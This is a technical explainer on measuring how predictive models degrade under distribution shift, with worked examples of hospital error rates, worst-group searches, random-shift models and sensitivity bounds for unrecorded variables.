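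The next table shows the measures applied to the 1,000 patients, again with a 20% limit. Gupta and Rothenhäusler hold no variables fixed, but the derivation also works when some are fixed, if the analyst rescales the tilt separately at each value of F.

| What can shift | Threshold share | Stability radius (nats) | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record, including the model's error | 0.61 | 0.024 | 0.98 |
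| Disease and testing | 0.48 | 0.113 | 0.89 |
| Testing, with disease fixed | 0.44 | 0.172 | 0.84 |
| Disease only | 0.29 | 0.555 | 0.57 |
| Testing only, nothing fixed | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

For disease alone to raise the error to 20%, the share of sick patients would have to rise from 20% to 69%. A change in the overall testing rate can never raise it that far, because the error among tested patients is only 18%. Testing is still dangerous when clinicians become worse at choosing whom to test, but a one-variable s-value doesn't measure that, so an analyst who computed only the two one-variable s-values would wrongly conclude that testing is harmless. It is better to use these values to find variables worth measuring at a new site, a use Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend, than to rule variables out.

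Based on their own experience, they suggest treating an s-value above 0.6 as a warning, but they also say the threshold should depend on how much shift one expects. Basing the threshold on the expected shift is more useful here. When disease and testing are allowed to shift, this model's s-value stays above 0.6 for every limit below about 31%, which is two and a half times its average error. A fixed cutoff of 0.6 would therefore label the model unstable under almost any limit a hospital might choose.

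Solving for the size of the shift therefore only postpones the judgement about which shifts are plausible. Somebody still has to decide whether 0.113 nats is a lot, and the best evidence is again how much real hospitals differ. It also helps to describe the tilted population in words, because a clinician may have no view on nats but can say whether a hospital could plausibly have 19% untested sick patients.

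### Why large degradations are harder to study

Estimating the radius means replacing M(t) with a sample average. Namkoong and colleagues prove how accurate any estimator can be for costs with no upper limit, such as waiting times or money. They consider costs R that are never negative and for which the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like exp(−σx). Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of the best possible estimator shrinks like

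n^(−1/2) or n^(−α/(σL)), whichever is slower

where α is a number between ½ and 1 that describes the shape of the tail. (This α has nothing to do with the retained share.)

Suppose σ = 1, so the average cost is at most 1, and α = 0.8. The error then shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2) for limits up to 1.6. At a limit of 3.2, the rate slows to n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data instead of four.

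A higher limit requires a larger t, and once t exceeds half of σ, the variance of exp(tR) can be infinite. A few of the largest costs in the sample then determine the estimate. Averaging the sampled costs is still the best one can do, because the paper's lower bound applies to every estimator. The proof constructs two distributions that have the same shape up to a large cost and differ beyond it, so they are hard to distinguish from a sample even though their radii differ. If σ itself is unknown, the error can't shrink faster than 1/log n, which is extremely slow.

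Error rates can't exceed 1, so estimates based on them still converge at the usual rate, but they get noisier as the limit rises. In the patient table, if the analyst estimates the conditional losses by group averages, the radius for a 20% limit has a standard error of about 0.04 nats and a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.20. For a 40% limit, the radius is 1.0 nats and its standard error is 0.24. The standard error is larger because untested sick patients then make up 57% of the tilted population, and the sample has only 60 of them.

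When S contains many variables, Namkoong et al. and Gupta and Rothenhäusler both put a fitted m̂ into the formula without the correction that protects the worst-group estimator against errors in m̂. If m̂ memorised which patients the model got wrong, the estimated radius would be 0.024 nats instead of 0.113. The threshold share is easier to trust in this respect because an analyst can find it with the debiased estimator.

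### Does a larger radius predict better performance later?

Namkoong and colleagues tested this on two problems. The first was a simulated queue in which one server handles three types of job and delays become more costly the longer they last. A neural network trained on the simulator had the lowest average cost, 1,869, compared with 1,904 for a classical rule that serves the job with the highest product of current cost and service rate. But at a limit of about twice the network's average cost, the classical rule had a slightly larger radius (0.236 against 0.225), and the gap widened at higher limits. The classical rule was also more robust when the researchers simulated five shifts, including sudden surges in arrivals and gradually slower service.

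In the second problem, three models used survey answers from low-income Americans in 2015 to predict whether a person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. Ten variables could shift, including health, education, employment and home visits by health workers.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability radius (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.965 |
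| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.709 |

The three models had similar average error, but the boosted trees had the smallest radius and did much worse than the other two on surveys from later years. They had relied heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed.

This is encouraging evidence for using the radius to compare models, though it comes from only three models. The error limit was also extreme, at 44%, although the boosted trees remained the least stable for limits between 28% and 50%. Logistic regression had a clearly larger radius than the random forest, but the two performed about equally well in later years, so the radius did not predict how they would compare. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that the measure may still be too conservative for such comparisons.

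### Allowing the records themselves to change

All of these sizes assume that a new population contains the same kinds of case as the old one. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, drop that assumption. Their search can reweight a record and also alter its contents, for example by changing a laboratory value, as measurement error might. They measure the size of the change by optimal transport, the approach behind the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest terms, the cost of changing one record is

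θ₁ · weight · (distance moved)² + θ₂ · (cost of the change in weight)

The analyst chooses θ₁ and θ₂. A record's true answer can't change. If θ₁ is infinite, records can't be moved, and with a suitable penalty on the weights the result is again the stability radius, multiplied by θ₂. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights can't increase and the search can only alter records.

This problem has a dual form too. For a 0-or-1 loss, the search again comes down to one number, h. Let d* be the squared distance from a record to the nearest input that the model would get wrong. If h is greater than θ₁ · d*, the search moves the record to that input. It then gives the record a weight proportional to

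exp((h − θ₁ · d*)₊ / θ₂)

A record that the model already gets wrong has d* = 0, so it doesn't move and gets the largest weight. A record close to the model's decision boundary moves across it and gets slightly less weight, while a record far from the boundary doesn't move. The calculation therefore requires access to the model itself.

In a toy example with two inputs, reweighting alone concentrated weight on a few points near the boundary, and altering inputs alone moved many points a long way. Combining the two gave more moderate changes. Blanchet and colleagues also compared small neural networks that predicted income, public insurance coverage and deaths from COVID-19. Networks trained to withstand altered inputs were the most stable when the measure penalized altering inputs only lightly, and networks trained to give more weight to high losses were the most stable when it penalized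 reweighting only lightly. This is a useful check that the measure works as intended, though unsurprising, because each training method resembles the test on which it did best.

They also measured how sensitive a model was to each feature by letting only that feature shift. An indicator for American Indian people was among the features the income model was most sensitive to. Accuracy was 72% for the worst-served racial group, compared with 82% overall. Training the network to withstand changes in that one indicator raised the worst group's accuracy more than training it to withstand changes in all the racial features.

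Moving records lets the shifted distribution include values that are absent from the evaluation set, but it requires new assumptions. The analyst has to decide how many years of age are as far apart as one unit of blood pressure, and how heavily to penalize either change relative to a change in a record's weight. The method also assumes that the true answer stays the same after the move, which is reasonable for a measurement error but less so for a patient who is really older. When θ₁ is infinite and the loss is 0 or 1, the method ranks records by their own loss, the same weakness as in the first row of the s-value table.

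### Shifts as many small accidents

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann argue that the worst case is often too pessimistic, because even a very small shift can overturn a result if someone chooses it for that purpose. Differences between real populations may instead come from many small chance variations in recruitment, referral and local practice, which have no common direction.

The random-shift model makes this precise. Divide all possible cases, including their true answers, into a large number of equally likely cells. To create a new population, multiply the probability of each cell by an independent random factor with mean 1, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. For any function f of a case, the difference between its average in the evaluation set and its average in the new population is then roughly normal, with mean 0 and

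variance ≈ (1/n + v) · variance of f

where v is the variance of the random factors divided by the number of cells. The term 1/n is ordinary sampling noise, and v is the extra variation between populations, which a larger evaluation set can't reduce.

The same v applies to every f, so an analyst can estimate v from the averages of recorded variables at a new site and apply it to the model's loss, which she can't observe there. Suppose the averages at other hospitals typically differ by a tenth of a standard deviation beyond sampling noise, so v = 0.01. The model's error rate is 12.2%, with a standard deviation of 32.7 points between patients. The 95% range for the next hospital is therefore 12.2 ± 6.7 points, or 5.5% to 18.9%, compared with ± 2.0 points from sampling noise alone.

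Random shifts do less damage than worst-case shifts of the same size because their effects mostly cancel. In the worst case, a small shift can move the average of f by about √(2 · KL) standard deviations. A random shift with the same divergence typically moves it by that amount divided by the square root of the number of cells, or a tenth as much with 100 cells.

*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) offers some evidence that real shifts can resemble those in the random-shift model. It compares sales of 50 items across ten stores. The paper converts the variables into uncorrelated combinations and plots the standardised differences between stores against a normal distribution. If the stores differed only by sampling noise, the points would follow a line with a slope of 1. Instead, they follow a roughly straight but steeper line, as the random-shift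 model predicts.

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) allows for both kinds of change. In its model, a systematic shift in a few recorded variables comes first (a hospital might specialise in older patients, for example) and many random perturbations follow. The method reweights for the systematic shift and treats the rest as extra variance, because weights fitted to every random difference become unstable. On three datasets with many sites, it estimated average outcomes at a target site more accurately than methods that only reweight. Its intervals also contained the true value more often when the usual intervals were too narrow.

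The random-shift model is useful for estimating how a predictive model will probably perform at a new site of the same kind as existing ones, such as another shop in the same chain. It needs some information about how sites differ, although Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann show that an analyst can sometimes estimate this variation from one dataset by comparing several estimators that should agree. It also assumes that a new site is as likely to be easier for the predictive model as harder. That may not hold, since the first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in outside studies than at the supplier's own sites.

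A worst-case search is the better choice when one identifiable thing may change a lot, or when failure at a single site would be serious. Eastfield tests 54% of its patients, compared with 30% at the first hospital, a difference of about half a standard deviation. With v = 0.01, this is about five times the typical random difference. It would probably appear as a point far from the line on a plot like Zhang and Rothenhäusler's. An analyst who saw it should treat testing as a systematic shift and search over it directly.

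## Describing the shift that was found and checking it

A worst-group search returns a weight for each patient in the evaluation set, and few clinicians could use a list of 1,000 weights. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that subgroup results in regulatory submissions mostly serve to label the device, and a label has to describe the group in words. The analyst therefore has to identify what distinguishes the worst group from everyone else, then check that description on patients who were not used in the search.

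### From weights to a rule

The easiest way to start is to compare the worst group with the whole sample one variable at a time, but this can miss a change in how two variables are related. When only testing can shift, the worst half of the 1,000 patients has an error rate of 18.4%. The main problem in this group is that a test order no longer helps to tell who is sick. Comparing one variable at a time shows only that the share of tested patients rises from 30% in the sample to 40% in the group, while the share who are sick stays at one in five. From this, a reader would conclude that the model has trouble at hospitals that order somewhat more tests. To find the main problem, the analyst has to compare pairs of variables, or look at the sick and the healthy separately.

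Comparing variables that the search didn't use also helps. For example, if the worst group contained unusually many night admissions, a clinician might recognise the reason at once.

A short rule is often clearer still. The model makes 76 errors on the 220 patients who fit the rule "sick and untested, or healthy and tested", a rate of 34.5%, compared with 5.9% on everyone else. All 220 belong to the worst group. The other 280 members are there only because the analyst asked for half of the patients, so the rule describes the model's weakness better than the full group does. No single condition works as well, with error rates of 25% among the sick and 18% among the tested.

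With many variables, some rules will pick out groups with high error rates by chance. Suppose the analyst divides the 1,000 patients at random into 20 groups of 50. The highest error rate among the groups will be about 21% on average, compared with 12.2% overall, even though the groups don't differ in any real way. A search through thousands of rules can find far more extreme groups.

The remedy is to set some patients aside before the search, then count the model's errors among those set-aside patients who fit the rule. If the analyst sets aside half of the 1,000 patients, about 110 of them will fit the rule. An error rate of 34.5% among 110 patients has a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 43%, which is far enough above 12.2% to confirm the weakness. This step is needed even with cross-fitting. Cross-fitting keeps a patient's own loss out of the decision to select that patient, but a rule fitted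 to all the selections still indirectly uses every patient's loss.

### Thirteen rules for a hospital model

Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, based a procedure called AFISP on these ideas. It first finds the group on which the model performs worst at each of a range of retained shares, and takes the largest one where performance is below a chosen threshold. It then trains a second model, made up of short rules, to distinguish patients in that group from the others. Finally, it tests how well the original model performs on the patients who fit each rule.

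The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or unexpectedly need intensive care. The model is their own version of the advanced alert monitor, which 19 hospitals have used, so the results don't apply to the original. They trained the model at one hospital and evaluated it on 60,998 encounters from five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. The search could use 91 variables, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex and the circumstances of admission.

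The model's AUROC was 0.986 on the full evaluation set and 0.919 on the worst 5% of patients. For the threshold, the researchers used the AUROC of another model that stood in for existing practice, 0.944, which led them to study the worst tenth. The rules came from SIRUS, a method that grows many decision trees on random parts of the data and keeps the combinations of conditions that recur across trees. Each rule could contain up to three conditions. After tests for significance and size of effect, 13 rules remained, including these:

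| Rule | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

Nine of the 13 rules combine two conditions, so a breakdown by one variable at a time would not have produced them. But many of the rules overlap. For example, the rule "acute respiratory failure and no bronchitis" covers 1,095 patients, almost as many as respiratory failure alone.

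The rules describe the worst tenth only loosely. When the researchers set the rule-based model to flag 80% of the worst tenth, it also flagged about 14% of everyone else. Because there are nine times as many patients outside the worst tenth as in it, only about 39% of the flagged patients belonged to it.

The evidence for individual rules is also weaker than it looks. The paper's main text describes no separate sample for confirming them. It reports a p-value below 0.0001 for every rule, but the interval for "nonspecific lung disease and no infection" includes the threshold of 0.944. The test compared 100 resampled AUROCs with the threshold and may have treated them as 100 independent measurements, which would make the p-values much too small. The rules at the top of the table have intervals far below the threshold, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on these p-values.

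A group can also have a low AUROC because of its mix of patients. Patients who all have sepsis and respiratory failure include few easy cases, so they are harder to rank even if the model's risk estimates are as accurate for them as for other patients. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery had a substantially higher AUROC for Black patients than for White patients, and the gap shrank when the researchers matched patients with similar characteristics. It is therefore worth checking a group's error rate or log loss before concluding that the model is bad for it.

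The AFISP paper compares AFISP with Slice Finder, an older program that checks every combination of up to two conditions. Slice Finder examined 34,716 combinations and flagged 748, including all 13 of AFISP's. In a simulation with one planted weak group, Slice Finder found the group in about 95% of runs and AFISP in about 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. AFISP ran much faster when there were thousands of variables. A reviewer can read 13 combinations more easily than 748, but someone who needs to know about every weak group may prefer the longer list.

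They also tested whether more data would improve the model's performance on patients with anaemia and lung disease. They retrained the model with extra patients of this kind from the other hospitals and kept the rest of the training data unchanged. With 2,000 such patients in the training data, the AUROC for this group rose to about the level of many of the other groups on the list, and the overall AUROC improved too. This is a good use of a rule, because collecting more patients requires a description of which ones to look for, and high weights alone don't provide one.

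### The sepsis study

A better check is to test the model at a second hospital. Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) did this with a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency departments. Their data from Hospital A covered 278,947 encounters over four years, of which 2.1% involved sepsis. They held out 10,000 encounters for evaluation and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the rest. Its 17 features came from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics.

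They put test orders in S, and demographics and sepsis status in F. The search could therefore change which patients the doctors tested, but not how old or how sick they were. They measured performance by accuracy.

Hospital B belonged to the same network and had 96,574 encounters. Its patients were of similar ages, but its doctors ordered lactate tests, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. As the retained share shrank, the proportion of tested patients in the worst groups at Hospital A rose, reaching 23% at a = 0.39. The researchers therefore expected accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the worst-case accuracy for that share. It was roughly equal to that worst-case accuracy, and well within the 95% confidence interval.

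This result is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital. The analysts also needed Hospital B's ordering rate to choose 0.39, although a hospital could easily supply that number before buying a model.

The close match is also a little odd. The search looks for the most harmful pattern of testing, so a hospital that merely tests more people should usually do better than the worst case. Hospital B's extra tests may have happened to follow a pattern close to the most harmful one, or something other than testing may also have lowered its accuracy. Sepsis was more common there, at 2.8%, and if the model misses most sepsis cases, the higher rate alone could lower accuracy by up to 0.7 percentage points.

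Accuracy is a poor measure for a condition as rare as sepsis. A model that never warned anyone would be right 97.9% of the time at Hospital A. The evaluation set had only about 210 sepsis cases, and because the search held the sepsis rate fixed, a worst group with a tenth of the patients would contain about 21. The model could miss all of them and lose only 2.1 points of accuracy in that group. An analyst who cares about missed cases should repeat the search with a loss that counts them more heavily.

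The same problem affects a comparison with qSOFA, a simple warning score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The random forest was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every retained share, even on the groups chosen because the random forest did worst on them. But this doesn't show which method would catch more sepsis. A score that caught every sepsis case and gave false alarms for 5% of the other patients would have an accuracy of 95.1%, lower than the model that never warns anyone.

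The researchers also trained a second random forest to be less sensitive to testing habits. They weighted each training case by one divided by the estimated probability of its test order, given the patient's sepsis status and demographics. In the reweighted data, doctors appear to order tests almost at random, so a test order is less useful to the model as a sign of sepsis. The researchers then evaluated each model on its own worst groups. The second model's performance degraded less as the groups got smaller, and the difference was significant at retained shares of 0.1 and below. This was the expected result of its training, which suggests that the search was measuring the right thing.

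To describe the worst groups, the researchers plotted the correlation between having sepsis and getting the test, which fell steadily as the groups became smaller. They concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A hospital could act on this warning, which has the same form as the one for the 1,000 patients. The researchers also judged the model safe under a wide range of testing habits, because accuracy fell only slightly when the test was ordered twice as often. This second conclusion is less well supported than the first, because accuracy is a poor measure of missed sepsis.

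### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues used worst-case loss to choose between models. Their warfarin data covered 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. Earlier research had found that a linear regression predicted the dose as well as more complicated methods on average. To test whether this was also true for small groups, Li and colleagues compared linear regression with ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small), boosted decision trees and a random forest. They allowed all of the patients' recorded features to shift.

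The linear model did about as well as the others at every retained share, down to 5%. This is a good reason to prefer it, since doctors can understand it more easily. But all four models had a weakness that the average loss didn't show. In the worst 5% of patients, the loss was as much as six times the average. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, so typical errors on that scale were up to about two and a half times as large.

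This study had no data from a later period or another source, so it can't show whether the worst-case figures predicted performance on such data. The satellite study can, because it included later images. Its models sorted satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use, and they learned from images taken up to 2013. The researchers computed worst-case losses on 11,483 other images from the same period, then examined 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

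The comparison covered four neural networks. Three started from networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images: a DenseNet trained in the ordinary way (ERM), a DenseNet trained with a penalty meant to make it rely on patterns that hold everywhere (IRM), and a DPN-68. The fourth started from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Log loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–18 | Log loss 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa 2016–18 | Log loss in Africa 2016–18 |
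|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

On the earlier images, the four models had almost the same accuracy, and the IRM network had the lowest average loss. But the CLIP-based model had a much lower worst-case loss than the others, and the gap widened as the retained share shrank. Consistent with its worst-case results, it had the highest accuracy and the lowest loss on the later images.

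Choosing by the worst-case figure therefore led to the right model, but its advantage over choosing by average loss varied by region. Average loss would have led to the IRM network, whose later loss was only 0.10 higher overall than the CLIP-based model's. In Africa, where all four models had their lowest accuracy, the difference was 1.38. This fits the method's purpose, which is to find models that fail badly on some part of the population.

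One correct choice among four models is still limited evidence. The researchers included the CLIP-based model because earlier work had already found it robust, so its success was unsurprising. Adding the true category to the shifting variables raised the worst-case loss considerably for all the models, because some categories are much harder than others. A real forecast would require deciding in advance whether the mix of categories might change.

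### Splitting a drop in performance

Once a hospital has used a model for a while, it may have enough cases with known answers to check the analysis directly. If Eastfield reported an average error rate of 17.0%, this would be below the worst case of 21.5% for a = 0.4, but the agreement could be accidental. The analyst should also check whether the four groups have the same error rates at Eastfield as at the first hospital, because the search assumed this. With 1,000 Eastfield patients, about 60 would be sick and untested, and the standard error of the model's error rate on them would be 6 percentage points, so only a large change in that group would be visible.

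If the model has got worse, the analyst will want to know why. Let X be the model's inputs, and let m₀(X) and m₁(X) be the conditional loss in the old and new populations. Then

change in average loss = [average of m₀ in the new population − average of m₀ in the old one] + average of (m₁ − m₀) in the new population

The first part is the effect of a different mix of inputs, and the second is the effect of a different relation between inputs and answers. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this formula and call the two parts covariate shift and outcome shift. They list several earlier methods for splitting an average drop into its causes, including one by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023).

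If the test order is the only input, reweighting on Eastfield's share of tested patients gives the 14.2% from earlier, so the different mix explains 2.0 points of the 4.8-point rise in error. The other 2.8 points arise because error rates are higher at Eastfield in both groups, at 21.1% instead of 18.0% among tested patients and 12.2% instead of 9.7% among untested ones.

The only thing that changed at Eastfield was whom the doctors tested, though an analyst could easily take those 2.8 points as a sign that the disease looks different there. If the analyst groups patients by both disease and testing, the mix explains all 4.8 points. The two parts of the formula are always arithmetically correct, but they are not necessarily causes. If a change remains after the analyst has included every recorded variable, something unrecorded may be responsible.

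### Testing for subgroups that got worse

An average can also hide a large drop in one group. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy is 85% at one hospital and 83% at another. This two-point drop may not matter much, but it could come from a much larger drop among a small number of patients.

Their method, SHIFT, tests for such groups. The user chooses the smallest group size that matters and the largest tolerable rise in loss, τ. SHIFT then tests the hypothesis that loss has not risen by more than τ in any group of at least that size. It runs a separate test for each part of the formula above.

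For the second part, SHIFT uses half of the data to fit m₀ and m₁, and selects the people for whom m₁ − m₀ is greater than τ. It then uses the other half to test whether the loss in this group rose by more than τ on average, correcting for errors in the fits much as the debiased estimator does. Because the test uses new cases, selecting a group that looked worse by chance in the first half can't by itself cause a false alarm. SHIFT may still miss a group that the fitted models failed to find.

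If SHIFT finds such a group, it runs a second round of tests to look for an explanation that involves only a few variables. The hypothesis is that a shift in those variables accounts for the drop. SHIFT keeps every explanation that the data don't reject, as a candidate for a person to investigate. With a small dataset, it will keep many explanations, including wrong ones.

In simulations where only a small group changed, SHIFT detected a changed relation between inputs and answers in 56% of datasets and a changed mix of inputs in 94%. Two general-purpose tests for differences between datasets detected these changes in at most 26% and 46%.

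Singh and colleagues also studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. They trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, which serves many people with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group containing 41.8% of the new patients. The most likely cause of both parts of the drop was the number of earlier emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records in different ways. After they corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a significant drop from the mix of inputs. Reweighting the first hospital's data could not have predicted this problem, because the number had only one definition there.

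In a second case, a model trained on Nebraska census data to predict public health insurance coverage was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. An update that changed the model only for the affected group, and only with respect to those variables, had an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining for everyone and 0.692 for the original model. The intervals for the two updates overlap, so it isn't clear that the narrower one was better overall. Full retraining appeared to make the model worse for some people, which the narrower update avoided, although the intervals for that group are very wide.

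### When the new site can share only summaries

Often a new hospital has no confirmed diagnoses yet, or can't share individual records. It may still be able to report some averages. *Entropic Projection Alignment* reweights the old labelled cases until their averages match those from the new site. Many sets of weights would do this, so the method chooses the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original data. The result is again an exponential tilt:

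weight of a case ∝ exp(ξ · Φ(x))

Φ(x) is the list of quantities whose averages must match, and the computer finds the numbers ξ that make them match. The average loss under these weights estimates the model's loss at the new site.

The choice of averages to match matters because two populations with the same mean can have very different error rates. A population with half its values at −1 and half at 1 has the same mean as one with half at −2 and half at 2, but a model that is wrong only for values above 1.5 would never fail in the first and would fail half the time in the second. The paper therefore divides the values of each input and of the model's prediction into ten bins each and matches the share of cases in every bin.

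Matching every variable separately may still not be enough. Suppose Eastfield reports that 20% of its patients are sick and 54% are tested. (The paper matches only inputs, but the same calculation works for the disease rate.) The smallest reweighting that fits both numbers raises testing to 89% among the sick and 45% among the healthy, and gives an estimated error of 14.4%. The true error is 17.0%, because Eastfield's extra tests all went to healthy people. If Eastfield also reported that 26% of its tested patients are sick, the estimate would be exactly right. The worst-group description is therefore useful for deciding what to ask. In that description, the danger was how selectively doctors order the test, so a single number about this is more useful than many separate averages.

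Sometimes no set of weights can match the summaries. For example, if the average age at the new site is higher than the age of the oldest patient in the evaluation set, the old data don't cover the new population. The paper's method then matches the averages as closely as possible, but an analyst should treat the remaining mismatch as a warning and not just accept the estimate.

The paper also proves a limit on the error of its estimates, which holds if Φ is detailed enough to express every disagreement between the models under consideration. The error is then at most the lowest combined loss that any one of these models achieves on the reweighted and new populations. This limit is small when one model could do well on both. When the same inputs lead to different answers at the new site, no such model exists, and the paper says that no reweighting method, including its own, can then be expected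 to give an accurate estimate.

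## Shifts in things the data did not record

Suppose that 5% of the first hospital's patients in each of the four groups in the patient table take a herbal supplement that distorts a blood value, and that the model gets all of them wrong. The hospital doesn't record supplement use. These patients account for 50 of the model's 122 errors.

| Group | Patients | Errors | Supplement users, all misclassified | Errors among the others |
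|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, untested | 60 | 36 | 3 | 33 of 57 |
| Healthy, tested | 160 | 40 | 8 | 32 of 152 |
| Sick, tested | 140 | 14 | 7 | 7 of 133 |
| Healthy, untested | 640 | 32 | 32 | 0 of 608 |
| All | 1,000 | 122 | 50 | 72 of 950 |

An analyst sees only the first three columns, which would look the same if the supplement didn't exist. Reweighting by disease and testing changes the sizes of the four groups but not the mix of patients inside them, so supplement users remain 5% of every reweighted population. Data from ten times as many patients would only make those three columns more precise.

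Now imagine a hospital with the same disease rate and testing habits, where half of the patients in each group take the supplement. The model is wrong about all of the users and 7.6% of the others, for an error rate of 53.8%. When a hidden variable has two values and is equally common in every group, its effect is

change in error = (error among people with the trait − error among people without it) × (change in the trait's share)

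Here that is 92.4 points × 0.45, or 41.6 points. Even if only 12% of patients took the supplement, the error would be 18.7%, slightly above the 18.4% that the search at a = 0.5 found for the worst change in testing.

### Which unrecorded changes have a bound

The supplement is a hidden variable that differs among patients in the data. Some of the 1,000 patients take it, so the evaluation set includes the model's errors on them, although nobody can tell which errors those are. An analyst who assumes a limit on how much more common a hidden trait could become can therefore bound its effect on the model's performance.

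The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. For example, a hospital might adopt a stricter definition of the disease, so that patients with the same records as before get different diagnoses. If the evaluation set already contains both diagnoses for such records, the change amounts to reweighting the diagnoses, and limiting the weights again bounds the error. Without a limit, the error could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

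Nobody can distinguish these two changes using the records alone. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons why the results of a medical trial might not carry over to other patients: an unrecorded trait may be more common, clinicians may deliver the treatment differently, or patients may affect one another's outcomes. In each case, an observer would see only that people with the same records had different outcomes.

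Reweighting gives no bound for cases outside the support, such as users of a new supplement that nobody at the first hospital took. A search that also alters records can reach some of these cases, but it assumes that the true answers stay the same. An analyst can check the recorded variables for missing kinds of case, but with hidden variables she can only assume that none are missing. In *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021) explicitly assume that every combination of recorded and hidden traits at the new location also occurs at the old one.

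### Ranking individual records

The record-level figure, 24.4% at a = 0.5, was too pessimistic about testing habits, but it is a useful safeguard here because it covers a shift in any hidden variable, as long as no weight exceeds 2. The analyst doesn't need to know what the variable is, or even whether there is one.

The bound is a little lower if disease and testing keep their original distribution. Each of the four groups then keeps its size, and its error rate can at most double. The rate for untested sick patients can only rise from 60% to 100%, since doubling it would give 120%. The four groups contribute 60, 80, 28 and 64 errors per 1,000 patients, so the bound is 23.2%.

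These figures cover moderate changes in a hidden variable, but not the hospital where half of the patients take the supplement. Supplement users there need a weight of 10, so a = 0.1, and the bound is 100% because the model is wrong about more than a tenth of the sample. The bound is more informative for more accurate models. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, its bound at a = 0.1 is 10%.

The record-level figure also counts cases where the recorded diagnosis was wrong. Suppose that in 40 of the 122 errors the model was right and somebody had entered the wrong diagnosis. If these mistakes happen at random, they are equally common in every kind of patient, so a change in the patient population would not make them more frequent. A shift could then double only the 82 real errors, which would put the bound at about 20%. A hospital could check this with fairly little effort by asking a second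 clinician to review the 122 misclassified patients.

Reviewing charts won't help when outcomes depend partly on chance, because the recorded outcomes are already correct. To remove the effect of chance on the bound, an analyst would have to know which errors came from chance and which came from something nobody recorded.

### Sensitivity models

In a sensitivity model, the analyst assumes a limit on the size of the hidden change, calculates the range of results possible within that limit, and then repeats the calculation for other limits. Most of these methods come from research on treatment effects. For example, Cornfield and colleagues calculated in 1959 that a genetic factor would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer, as Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022) recount in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity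 models*.

Nie and colleagues ask how a randomised trial's results would change at another location whose people differ in unrecorded ways. They split each person's weight into two factors:

weight = (weight from the recorded variables) × z, with 1/Γ ≤ z ≤ Γ

z describes how common a person's hidden traits are at the new location compared with the original one, among people with the same recorded values. If Γ = 1, hidden traits have the same distribution in both places. If Γ = 2, any hidden trait can be between half and twice as common at the new location. Finding the highest and lowest possible effect is then a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

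The same calculation works for a model's loss. With no other conditions, every error can get a weight of Γ, so the upper bound for the patient table is Γ times 12.2%. At Γ = 10 that is 122%, which is impossible. Nie and colleagues' main contribution is to tighten such bounds by requiring the weighted averages of the recorded variables to match those at the new location. If the new hospital has the first hospital's mix of disease and testing, z must average 1 within each of the four groups. The bounds become:

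| Γ | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 1.5 | 8.1% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 65.3% |

At Γ = 2 the highest rate is 22.0% instead of 23.2%, because z can't fall below one half. The 24 untested sick patients whom the model gets right must keep at least half their weight, so the error rate in their group can't exceed 80%. The hospital with many supplement users is within the range for Γ = 10.

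An analyst can combine this with a known change in the recorded variables. The model's error rate at Eastfield, which tests more healthy patients, is 17.0% if nothing unrecorded differs. With Γ = 2, it could be between 8.5% and 31.6%.

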